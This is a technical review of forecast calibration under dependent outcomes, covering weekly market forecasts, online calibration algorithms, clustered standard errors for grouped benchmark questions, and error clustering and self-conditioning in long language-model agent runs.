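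Those p-values are probably too small, because the test estimates the variance from a period with only one episode. The two weeks were three weeks apart, so any set of 22 separate windows contains at most one of these declines. The chance of seeing at most one in 22 would be about 2% if the true probability were 24%, and 11% if it were 16%. The prior shift lowered the average forecasts to 4.7% and 4.2%.

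The paper's practical advice to anchor forecasts of market events to the long-run base rate still holds, but the measured size of the improvement is much less certain, and so is its value to an investor. Zając and Dyrek used a half-Kelly rule, which invests half the share of wealth that would maximise long-run growth if the forecasts were right. The rule returned 3.1% a year with Jev's raw forecasts and 14.5% with the shifted ones. However, with the shifted forecasts it kept an average of 98% of the money in an index fund, and keeping all of it there returned 15.3%. In a falling market, the raw forecasts would have looked better.

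### A low ECE without skill

Jev's raw forecasts with headlines fall in only two of the ten bins that Zając and Dyrek used for the ECE. When forecasts are that concentrated, the ECE is little more than the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event. After the shift, the average forecast was 0.364 and the frequency was 0.379, a difference of 0.015, which is the reported ECE. That ECE mostly measures how close these 87 weeks happened to come to the long-run average.

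A forecaster who always stated the true probability would average an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 to 0.08 on records with this much overlap, and would get 0.10 or more on over a quarter of them. Jev's ECE would not be surprising for a perfectly calibrated forecast, either before or after the shift.

The base rate had an ECE of 0.010 without using any news, and no version of Jev had a significantly better Brier score than the base rate. The AUROC values don't show skill either. Jev's values are between 0.45 and 0.56, and the base rate, which hardly changes, got 0.352, so AUROC is very unstable over 88 weeks.

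The same thing happened with the Markov-switching model over a much longer record. In 1,771 weeks of forecasts, isotonic regression lowered its ECE from 0.031 to 0.014 by moving forecasts towards the base rate, but the Brier score rose slightly, from 0.232 to 0.234. The uncorrected model did have skill at forecasting declines of more than 10%, with an AUROC of 0.81 and a log score of 0.152, compared with 0.191 for the base rate (p = 0.006).

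### Calibration for any sequence of outcomes

The corrections so far assume that the future will resemble the past, but another line of work assumes nothing about how outcomes arise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the forecasts fail.

The forecaster has to randomise. If the opponent sees each forecast in advance, it can make the event happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. In Foster and Vohra's game, the opponent knows the past forecasts and the forecaster's method, but not the random draw that decides the next forecast.

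A later algorithm by Foster shows how randomising helps. It divides the scale into bins, for example of width 0.1, forecasts only their midpoints, and records how often the event happened after each one. If the frequency for some midpoint lies within its bin, the algorithm forecasts that midpoint. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring midpoints where the lower one was too low and the upper one too high. Suppose the event followed 46% of forecasts of 0.35 and 38% of forecasts of 0.45. The first frequency is 0.06 above the top of its bin, and the second is 0.02 below the bottom of its bin. The algorithm then forecasts 0.35 with probability 0.02/(0.06 + 0.02), or 25%, and 0.45 otherwise.

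If the event happens, the error at 0.35 grows and the error at 0.45 shrinks, and if it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. With these probabilities, the two effects, each weighted by the size of the existing error, cancel on average whatever the opponent does. The errors therefore grow more slowly than the number of forecasts.

Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, state the guarantee in terms of a total calibration error, which is the sum over all forecast values of the absolute difference between the actual and expected number of events. Foster and Vohra's bound on this total grows as T^(2/3) for T forecasts. The exponent comes from balancing two errors that depend on the spacing ε between allowed forecasts. Rounding adds up to about εT, while chance errors spread over 1/ε values add up to about √(T/ε), and the two are equal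 when ε is T^(−1/3). Dai and Fishelson lowered the exponent from 0.6667 to 0.6629.

The error per forecast shrinks as T^(−1/3). For 88 weeks, this is 0.22 before constant factors, which is twice Jev's offset. The new exponent changes this figure by less than 0.01. A weaker condition, smooth calibration, allows errors at neighbouring forecast values to cancel. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) confirms that the best possible rate for smooth calibration is T^(−1/2). For 88 weeks, this is about 0.11.

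The guarantee holds under any serial dependence because it concerns only the frequencies in the observed sequence. But it doesn't make the forecasts informative. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) ran Foster's algorithm on five years of hourly rain data from Pittsburgh. After about 2,000 forecasts, the algorithm predicted 0.35 every time, close to the overall frequency of 0.37.

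### Online Platt scaling with calibeating

*Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2016) set out the more useful task of taking another model's forecasts and making them calibrated without losing much accuracy. Gupta and Ramdas do this in two stages. The first is Platt scaling with a slope a and an offset b that change after every outcome. They start at a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the forecast unchanged, and each update is

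new (a, b) = old (a, b) − 10 × A⁻¹ × gradient.

The gradient is (p − y) × (logit of the original forecast, 1), where p is the corrected forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A is a 2 × 2 matrix that starts at 100 times the identity and grows with every gradient, so later steps are smaller.

If Jev first states 0.48 and the index doesn't fall, b drops to about −0.05, and the next forecast of 0.48 becomes 0.47. If the index falls, that next forecast becomes 0.49. At this pace, the method would take about 30 weeks to remove half of a steady ten-point offset.

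The guarantee compares the total log score with that of the best fixed a and b, chosen with hindsight from those with a² + b² ≤ B². The excess is at most

2(eᴮ + 10B) log T + 1,

provided that B is at least 1, T is at least 10 and the original forecasts stay between 0.01 and 0.99. To include a correction as large as Jev's prior shift, B must be about 1.1. For 88 weeks the bound is then about 1.4 per forecast, which is useless, since always stating 0.5 gives a log score of 0.69. The bound would fall to 0.024, the difference between raw Jev's log score and the base rate's, after about 11,000 weeks. It describes the worst case, and the method should usually do much better.

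Even the best fixed Platt map can be miscalibrated, so the second stage applies calibeating, which Foster and Hart introduced in *Calibeating* (2022). It sorts the corrected forecasts into bins and treats the bins only as labels for similar cases. Gupta and Ramdas test two versions:

- Tracking is histogram binning that updates after every outcome.
- Hedging runs a separate copy of Foster's randomised algorithm within each bin.

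Tracking had the lowest calibration error on four public datasets, both when the cases were in random order and when Gupta and Ramdas sorted them to create drift. They prove no calibration guarantee for tracking, but hedging has one. After T forecasts, with bins of width ε, its expected calibration error is at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√T) for any sequence. Even with the best choice of ε, which is 0.1, lowering that bound to 0.10 takes 160,000 forecasts, or about 3,000 years at one forecast a week.

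Tracking would have helped Jev little. Nearly all the forecasts would have fallen into a few bins, so tracking would have replaced them with the recent frequency of declines, much as the fitted Platt map probably did.

### When outcomes arrive late

These methods also assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast, but Jev's outcomes arrive four weeks after the forecast. One solution is to run four copies of the method, each handling every fourth week, but each copy would then learn from only 22 outcomes. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, avoid this split by building the forecaster around a learning algorithm that tolerates delay. For a method related to adaptive conformal inference, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves that the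 error in coverage is at most (b + τη)/(ηT), where b is the range of possible outcomes, η is the step size and τ is the delay. When η is small compared with b, increasing the delay from one step to four barely changes this bound.

The small number of separate outcomes is a bigger problem for Jev than the delay. Asking the same question every day would produce about five times as many forecasts, but over the same 22 windows. Asking each Friday about the following week would give 88 windows that don't overlap, and each outcome would be known in time for the next forecast.

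## Question sets that share passages, events or forecast dates

The dates of weekly market forecasts show where they overlap. Other records contain groups of related questions, which make a calibration check less precise and can make a correction look better than it is. A reading test has several questions about each passage. A forecasting benchmark includes questions on whether a price will be higher in 7, 30 and 90 days, and sometimes repeats them two weeks later. Prediction markets split one quantity, such as the price bitcoin will reach in May, into a series of yes-or-no questions.

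### Standard errors for grouped questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for such data. If question i has score sᵢ and the average of all n scores is s̄, the squared standard error of the average is

(1/n²) × the sum over groups of (the group's total of sᵢ − s̄)².

Squaring the sum of a group's deviations gives the squared deviation of each question plus twice the product of the deviations for each pair of questions. The squared deviations alone give the ordinary standard error. The products increase it when scores in a group deviate in the same direction, and roughly cancel when the scores are unrelated. Unlike the design-effect formula, this formula needs no estimate of the correlation and allows groups of different sizes.

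Miller measured both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets. The last column below follows from the squared ratio of the two.

| Question set | Shared within a group | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |
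| MGSM | Problem, in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but provides almost three times as much information. It has three or four questions per passage instead of 16, and the answers within a passage are less correlated. If all groups in a set were the same size, the ratios would imply a correlation of about 0.54 within DROP's passages and 0.09 within RACE-H's.

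The formula works for any number attached to each question, so it also gives the standard error of a calibration gap if the analyst replaces the score with the stated confidence minus the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose a model states 0.80 for each of 1,000 answers and is right on 75%. The ordinary standard error of the five-point gap is 1.4 points, so the gap looks decisive at 3.6 standard errors. If grouping inflates the standard error as much as it does in MGSM, the standard error becomes 2.6 points and the gap is only 1.9 standard errors.

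The inflation for accuracy also applies to the gap only because confidence is constant in this example. In general, errors in confidence can be less correlated than the answers, so the analyst has to apply the formula to the differences themselves.

### Resampling whole groups

Miller considers the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random, unnecessary for a simple average. It is useful for a PIT histogram or a reliability diagram, which have many parts, but the analyst must redraw whole groups:

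1. List the groups, for example 100 passages.
2. Draw 100 passages at random with replacement, keeping every answer in each. A passage drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recompute the height of each histogram bar, or the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each bin.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results for each bar or bin.

Suppose each of the 100 passages has ten questions, and 130 of the 1,000 PIT values fall below 0.1 instead of the expected 100. If the answers were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be 9.5, and the excess would be strong evidence of miscalibration. If all ten values from a passage always fell in the same histogram bar, the standard deviation would be 30, and an excess of this size would be unremarkable. Resampling individual answers would give a standard deviation of about 9.5 in both cases.

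A calibrated model will have at least one of ten bars outside its 95% range about 40% of the time, so judging the whole histogram requires wider ranges. Chance errors inflate the ECE, and resampling adds more of them, so the resampled values centre above the observed one. The signed differences in step 3 avoid most of this problem. If the analyst has also fitted a recalibration map, they should refit it in each repetition, because otherwise the ranges leave out the uncertainty in the map.

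Choosing how to group forecasts can be harder than resampling the groups. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes some questions from prediction markets and builds others from data series such as share prices. The test's 791 yes-or-no outcomes came from 400 questions asked on two dates, but only 355 of those questions were distinct. An analyst could resample the 791 outcomes, the 400 questions or the 355 distinct questions, but only resampling the distinct questions keeps all the repeats of a question together.

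Murphy resampled the 791 outcomes when comparing the system with its competitors, and notes that this ignores the dependence between horizons of the same question. The system beat Cassi, a competing forecaster, by 2.4 points on a 100-point accuracy index, with a p-value below 0.05, but the p-value is probably too small because of this dependence. Resampling distinct questions would still miss some dependence, since two questions may depend on the same election or interest-rate decision.

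### When the correction has already seen the question

Murphy also applied Platt scaling to the forecasts and checked it by leaving out one record at a time, fitting the scaling to all the other records and then correcting the omitted forecast. Those other records can include forecasts for the same question at other dates and horizons. Murphy warns that the resulting estimates may be optimistic and do not establish how well the correction works on unseen questions.

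Suppose, as an extreme case, that every question appears twice with the same forecast and outcome, and that different questions have different forecasts. When one record is omitted for testing, a map flexible enough to treat every forecast separately could predict its outcome perfectly from the duplicate, even if the forecasts were worthless. That perfect score wouldn't carry over to new questions, which have no duplicates in the data. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it can't fit each forecast separately, and the leak from duplicates matters less.

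Murphy also tried a more flexible version that adds an offset for each of the nine sources of questions:

corrected p = σ(a × logit(p) + b + offset for the source),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A penalty on large offsets pulls them towards zero, so that a source with few questions mostly follows the shared map. The Rand Forecasting Initiative, for example, supplied only ten records, all of which resolved as "no". Its offset would push later forecasts down, and leaving out one record would still leave nine that support the push, some of which might repeat the same question.

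The offsets were meant to correct the system's tendency to be overconfident on Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. An offset can correct only part of this problem. If events forecast at 0.9 happen 80% of the time and events forecast at 0.1 happen 20% of the time, the offset that turns 0.9 into 0.8 also turns 0.1 into 0.05, which is further from the observed 20%. Correcting both forecasts requires a separate slope for the source. The DBnomics forecasts also came from a simple statistical model rather than the language model, so their offset does not correct the language model's confidence.

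Calibration produced no statistically clear overall gain for the main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests on another model, Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the accuracy index by 0.72 points when the model was given market prices and 1.48 when it was not. The version with offsets raised it by 0.98 and 1.80. At an index of about 70, the additional gain from the offsets corresponds to an improvement of less than 0.002 in Brier score. Fitting that many offsets to 355 questions and scoring them on the same questions would make the Brier score look about 0.004 better than it should. Leaving out single records and penalising the offsets both reduce this bias, but the remaining bias could still explain the additional gain.

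The remedy is to leave out all records of a question together, as Murphy did when choosing how to combine repeated runs. A realistic test must also use only outcomes known on the date of the forecast, as with Jev's weekly forecasts.

### A borrowed slope

An analyst without past outcomes might borrow a correction from another system, which avoids leakage but introduces another risk. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried this on GPT-5.1 with web search. They multiplied the log-odds of every forecast by √3, which an earlier system, AIA Forecaster, had used because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5. This turns 0.7 into 0.81 and 0.9 into 0.98.

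The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Yuan and colleagues did not test this 0.0025 difference for significance, and their test set contains several resolution dates for some questions, so it may be noise. But the borrowed slope clearly did not produce the improvement that would justify using it. One possible reason is that AIA Forecaster combined several runs. Averaging runs that disagree pulls a forecast towards one half, so the average may need sharpening even when a single run does not. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 without sharpening lowered the Brier score to 0.1417.

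The fixed slope also made related forecasts less consistent. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its opposite, the two add up to 1.2 before the correction and 1.34 after it. The average squared error in such sums rose by 61% in the tests.

Yuan and colleagues used related questions as evidence for revising forecasts. For each question, they generated others that constrain its answer, such as whether a candidate will win by 1% or by 5%. They then trained a small language model to revise the whole group of forecasts using the reasoning behind them. The Brier score fell to 0.1375, and violations of logical consistency fell by more than 80%. A version given ten runs of the same question instead of related questions scored 0.1382, not significantly different. The related questions therefore made the forecasts more consistent but probably contributed little to their accuracy.

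### Corrections learned from thousands of events

With enough resolved questions, fitted maps do much better. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, collected 11,355 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and split them by date. Their method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator (BBC), trains a one-billion-parameter language model to read a question and another model's forecast and return a distribution over the event's probability, whose mean is the corrected forecast. BBC learns from outcomes and from the spread of human forecasts.

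The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4 on the 1,614 test questions and for Qwen3-32B on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that none of the corrections were trained on.

| Correction | Claude Sonnet 4, Brier | Claude Sonnet 4, ECE | Qwen3-32B on Kalshi, Brier | Qwen3-32B on Kalshi, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
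| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| BBC | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On familiar sites, Platt scaling provides most of the gain. BBC's lower ECE there is weak evidence of better calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.02 on 1,614 independent questions split equally among ten bins, and more if the questions share events. BBC's improvement in Brier score is more credible, because BBC also ranked the events slightly better, which no increasing map of the original forecasts can do.

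On Kalshi, both ordinary maps made the forecasts worse, while BBC improved them. A likely cause is that the proportion of "yes" answers changed. On the original test questions, the corrected forecasts got more than 80% of answers right despite ranking events poorly, which is possible only if most questions have the same answer. On Kalshi they got only about 60% right. A map fitted to push forecasts towards the usual answer will push them too far when outcomes are more balanced. BBC uses the question's text, so it can distinguish some kinds of event.

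These corrections made forecasts less extreme, whereas the borrowed slope of √3 made them more extreme. So even the direction of the right correction depends on the forecaster and the questions.

### KalshiBench and a question of format

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions. The benchmark includes at most two questions from any series of recurring markets. If every series contributed two identical questions, dependence within series would produce a design effect of 2. The true design effect could be higher because separate series can depend on the same event and all the questions closed within 46 days.

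Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120. A perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.06 if the questions were independent and 0.08 if they all came in identical pairs. The ECE of 0.120 therefore suggests real miscalibration but is higher than the true amount.

The other models had ECEs between 0.284 and 0.395, and GPT-5.2 had the highest. The answer format probably explains much of these figures, which are too large for dependence to explain. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. Its probabilities were probably for its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" would have counted as a serious error.

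On that reading, GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, so it was overconfident by 15 points rather than 40. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 also answered "no" far more often than they gave probabilities below one half, while Claude's two counts nearly matched. Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but comparing GPT-5.2 with Claude can't support this if they were answering different questions. A recalibration map fitted to such a mixture would also be useless once the prompt made the format clear. Counting how often the stated probability contradicts the answer would reveal the problem before any correction.

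### Errors that an overall figure hides

Groups also matter when an analyst has plenty of data, because errors in different groups can cancel. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested Jev and Laya on identifying what a user wanted from a short request to a voice assistant. Laya is an open model that, like Jev, chooses among options and returns probabilities. For the multilingual version of Laya in Portuguese, temperature scaling reduced the overall ECE from 0.110 to 0.045. But the ECE was 0.312 for requests about dates and times, and the median across request types was 0.142.

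Part of that difference comes from the size of the groups. The comparison included any type of request with at least 30 items. Even if 30 answers were perfectly calibrated, they would have an average ECE of about 0.2 when spread evenly over the 15 bins. Brom and Weigang acknowledge this bias. A fairer comparison would use the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, with its standard error.

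The results across languages provide stronger evidence. A confidence threshold for Jev, chosen on English requests so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be correct, met that target in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region. An organisation that checked the threshold only in English would have accepted too many errors in most of the others.

A stricter standard called multicalibration requires the average difference between correctness and confidence to be small in every confidence bin of every group. Errors in one group on the list then can't cancel out errors in another, but meeting the standard takes much more data. With ten groups and 15 bins, 1,000 answers leave an average of fewer than seven per combination. Offsets with a penalty, like Murphy's, are a compromise that gives large groups their own correction and keeps small ones close to the shared map.

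### Successive forecasts of one event

If a model forecasts the same event on several dates and every forecast is compared with the final outcome, the PIT values are highly dependent because they share that outcome. Comparing each forecast with the next one avoids this.

Let pₜ be the forecast on date t. If the forecasts use past information properly, the next forecast must equal the current one on average:

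E[pₜ₊₁, given the forecasts so far] = pₜ.

A forecaster should not be able to predict its own revisions, because it should already have made any revision it could predict. To test this, an analyst can turn each revision from pₜ to pₜ₊₁ into a PIT value. The analyst draws a provisional outcome, which is "yes" with probability pₜ₊₁, and calculates its randomised PIT under the older forecast pₜ. For example, if the forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the PIT value is drawn from between 0.4 and 1, and a 30% chance that it is drawn from between 0 and 0.4. For the last forecast, the analyst uses the real outcome instead of a provisional one.

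Given the forecasts so far, the provisional outcome is "yes" with probability E[pₜ₊₁], which equals pₜ if the sequence is calibrated. The PIT value is then uniform whatever the earlier forecasts and PIT values were, so successive PIT values are independent. To apply the same construction to a numerical quantity, the analyst draws a value from the new distribution and evaluates the old distribution function at that value.

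The random draws weaken the test, as they do for right-or-wrong answers. Suppose forecasts near one half rise by an average of one percentage point per revision, with a standard deviation of five points. The average revision would be two standard errors above zero after about 100 revisions, whereas counting provisional outcomes would take about 10,000 revisions to show the drift as clearly.

The size of the revisions is another check. In a calibrated sequence the revisions are uncorrelated, so their squares, including that of the final step to 0 or 1, add up on average to the variance of the outcome, p₀(1 − p₀). Murphy describes one run of the system's forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The probability started at 0.50, fell to 0.05, rose to 0.65 and ended at 0.28, and the answer was no. The squares add up to 0.78, about three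 times the expected 0.25. One run is weak evidence, since a calibrated sequence could reach that total up to 32% of the time, but the same excess over many events would show that the system overreacts to the information it finds.

These checks require the event to stay the same. Of Murphy's 355 distinct questions, 45 appear on both forecast dates, but only those from prediction markets can qualify. The questions built from data series are about whether a value will be higher than on the day of the forecast, so a later date changes the event. Forecasts of different events can move together when the same news affects them, so an analyst who pools their revisions should resample whole dates.

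## Long task runs in which one error makes the next more likely

Errors in market forecasts are dependent because the forecasts cover overlapping weeks or share news, and errors on benchmark questions are dependent because the questions share passages. In a long task, a language model's own mistakes can create the dependence. An agent, which is a model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results, usually keeps its earlier steps in its context, including any mistakes. If a mistake makes the next one more likely, the agent's stated confidence can be correct on average but far too high after an error.

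### Planted errors in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task whose steps are easy. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs.

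A small constant error rate would also eventually ruin a long run, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy could fall during a long run because of the length of the context or the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length matters. But it fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

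Larger models handled long runs better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a related effect in small agents, which became more likely to make a tool call after seeing the same call fail. It attributes 83% of the effect to the call's text being in the context, whatever the call's result.

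Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Showing the other models only their most recent turns also helped, but asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. Thinking may not help as much in other tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some benchmarks, but less often on a logic test.

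### An error that persists

An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process 400 ledger records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier lines so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When every later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

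Each count after the planted error is right by Sinha's scoring, because it is one more than the last, even though it is wrong compared with the true count. The definition of a "right step" can therefore move the autocorrelation of correctness from near 0 to near 1, so an analyst has to choose one before checking the model's stated confidence.

Errors can become more common late in a run for other reasons. Serval's model also had to flag records it had seen before. Its error rate on this task rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The rate rose even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although that left just five late errors on each of the two computers used.

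### Right on average, overconfident after an error

A small invented example shows what self-conditioning can do to calibration. The results below are calculations from its assumptions, not measurements. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time after a right step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. Its long-run share of right steps, s, must satisfy

s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s),

which gives s = 5/6, or 83%. Suppose also that the model states a confidence of 83% at every step. A wrong step then has a randomised PIT value below 0.167, and a right step has one above it.

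| Previous step | Share of steps | Stated confidence | Actually right | PIT density below 0.167 | PIT density above 0.167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 83% | 83% | 90% | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Wrong | 17% | 83% | 50% | 3 | 0.6 |
| All steps | 100% | 83% | 83% | 1 | 1 |

The pooled PIT values are exactly uniform, and the model is auto-calibrated. Yet it is 33 percentage points overconfident after an error and 7 points underconfident after a correct step, because its forecasts do not depend on earlier outcomes.

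The dependence also distorts the ordinary check of average accuracy. The autocorrelation of correctness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so 1,000 steps give about as much information about average accuracy as 430 independent ones. The true standard error of the accuracy is 1.8 points, while the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives 1.2. A nominal 5% test would therefore reject this model's average confidence about 20% of the time, even though it is exactly right.

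The random draw in the PIT hides much of this dependence, so the PIT values have an autocorrelation of only 0.17. It takes about 144 steps for an autocorrelation of that size to be two standard errors above zero, compared with 25 steps for the autocorrelation of the outcomes themselves. The most direct check is to group steps by whether the previous step was right. In 1,000 steps, about 167 follow an error, and the 33-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy in that group would be more than eight standard errors.

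The example assumes that the chance of an error at each step depends only on the step before it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains, which make the same assumption, to agent runs, and warns that the results are meaningful only if the data pass checks of that assumption. A simple check is whether accuracy is lower after two errors in a row than after one.

### Using the last outcome

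No fixed map can correct this model. Its stated confidence is always 83%, so a fixed map turns every forecast into the same number, and the best such number is 83%. The PIT map changes nothing because the histogram is already flat. Even the adaptive maps used for exchange rates would probably react too slowly, since a series of errors lasts only two steps on average.

The correction has to use the last outcome as a second input, for example through Platt scaling with an offset that depends on whether the last step was right. Here the offset would add 0.59 to the log-odds after a right step, raising 83% to 90%, and subtract 1.61 after a wrong one, lowering 83% to 50%.

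The gain in log score is the KL divergence between the true and stated probabilities, averaged over the two cases:

- After an error, it is 0.5 log(0.5/0.833) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.167) = 0.294.
- After a right step, it is 0.9 log(0.9/0.833) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.167) = 0.018.

Weighting these by 1/6 and 5/6 gives an average gain of 0.064 per step, about twice the gain per forecast from the static Beta map on US inflation. Three quarters of the gain comes from the one step in six that follows an error. A bettor who knew both frequencies could use the e-value test to turn 1 unit into 100 in roughly 70 steps.

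The gain shrinks quickly if outcomes arrive late. If the latest known outcome is from two steps ago, the probabilities are 86% and 70% instead of 90% and 50%, and the gain falls to 0.011. If it is from three steps ago, the gain is 0.002.

### How errors cluster in current agents

Errors cluster in real agents too. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents based on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In software and computer-use tasks, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a right one, compared with 5 times in the invented example.

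A higher error rate after an error doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because some runs are harder than others. If 10% of runs had errors in 60% of their steps and the rest had errors in 1%, an error would be about 15 times as likely after an error as after a correct step, even if errors within each run were independent. In that case the run is a cluster, like the questions about one passage, and the share of errors so far would be a better basis for correcting the stated confidence than the last outcome alone.

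*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of failed actions from the difficulty of the task in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out written instructions. GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of its tasks in runs without a failed action and 33.3% in runs with one. The much smaller Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% and 8.2%. The researchers then paused runs and inserted one to three failed actions into the history, leaving the simulated house and the number of actions remaining unchanged. This lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Inserting neutral text of the same length also lowered it, so the failures themselves accounted for only 1.9 to 3.8 points.

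That is a small part of the 32-point gap for Qwen3-8B. The comparison is rough because the inserted failures did no damage, while natural errors can. Most of the gap probably comes from hard tasks and the real consequences of errors. If errors predict failure for any reason, an agent should lower its confidence after an error to stay calibrated. But a developer who hopes to prevent failures by removing errors from the history needs to know why errors predict failure.

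Removing errors from an agent's history can backfire. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With the history unedited, the new agent got 50% of the next targets right. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, accuracy fell to 44%. A note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Sinha and colleagues could safely hide old turns because their task had nothing outside the history where an error could remain.

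### Whether the outcome is known in time

Correcting confidence based on recent outcomes requires knowing whether the last step was right. Agents often get immediate feedback, but it may only confirm that an action ran. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their test cases, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but 393 of them still had a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved. A correction that treated those confirmations as successes would have raised the agent's confidence after a mistake.

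The record of a run may already contain better evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the runs. Studying only failed runs also leaves out mistakes that agents corrected in time.

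Agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. Rahman and colleagues report that only 30.5% of runs recovered after a first mistake, but they count a run as recovered only if it completes the whole task. A run in which the agent fixes a mistyped search but still fails the task would not count.

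An automatic judge could supply the missing outcomes, but Rahman and colleagues tried six large models as judges, and each found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on human labels, did better. Judging whether the latest step was wrong may be easier than finding the first mistake in a whole run, but a correction that uses a judge's verdicts should still be fitted to those verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the judge misses half the errors, accuracy will be lower after a step it approves than after a step that was actually right.

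### Confidence in a step and confidence in the run

An agent can state how likely its next action is to be right or how likely the whole run is to succeed, and either estimate can be calibrated when the other is not. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with an example of two steps that both succeed if a single coin toss lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25%, while the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

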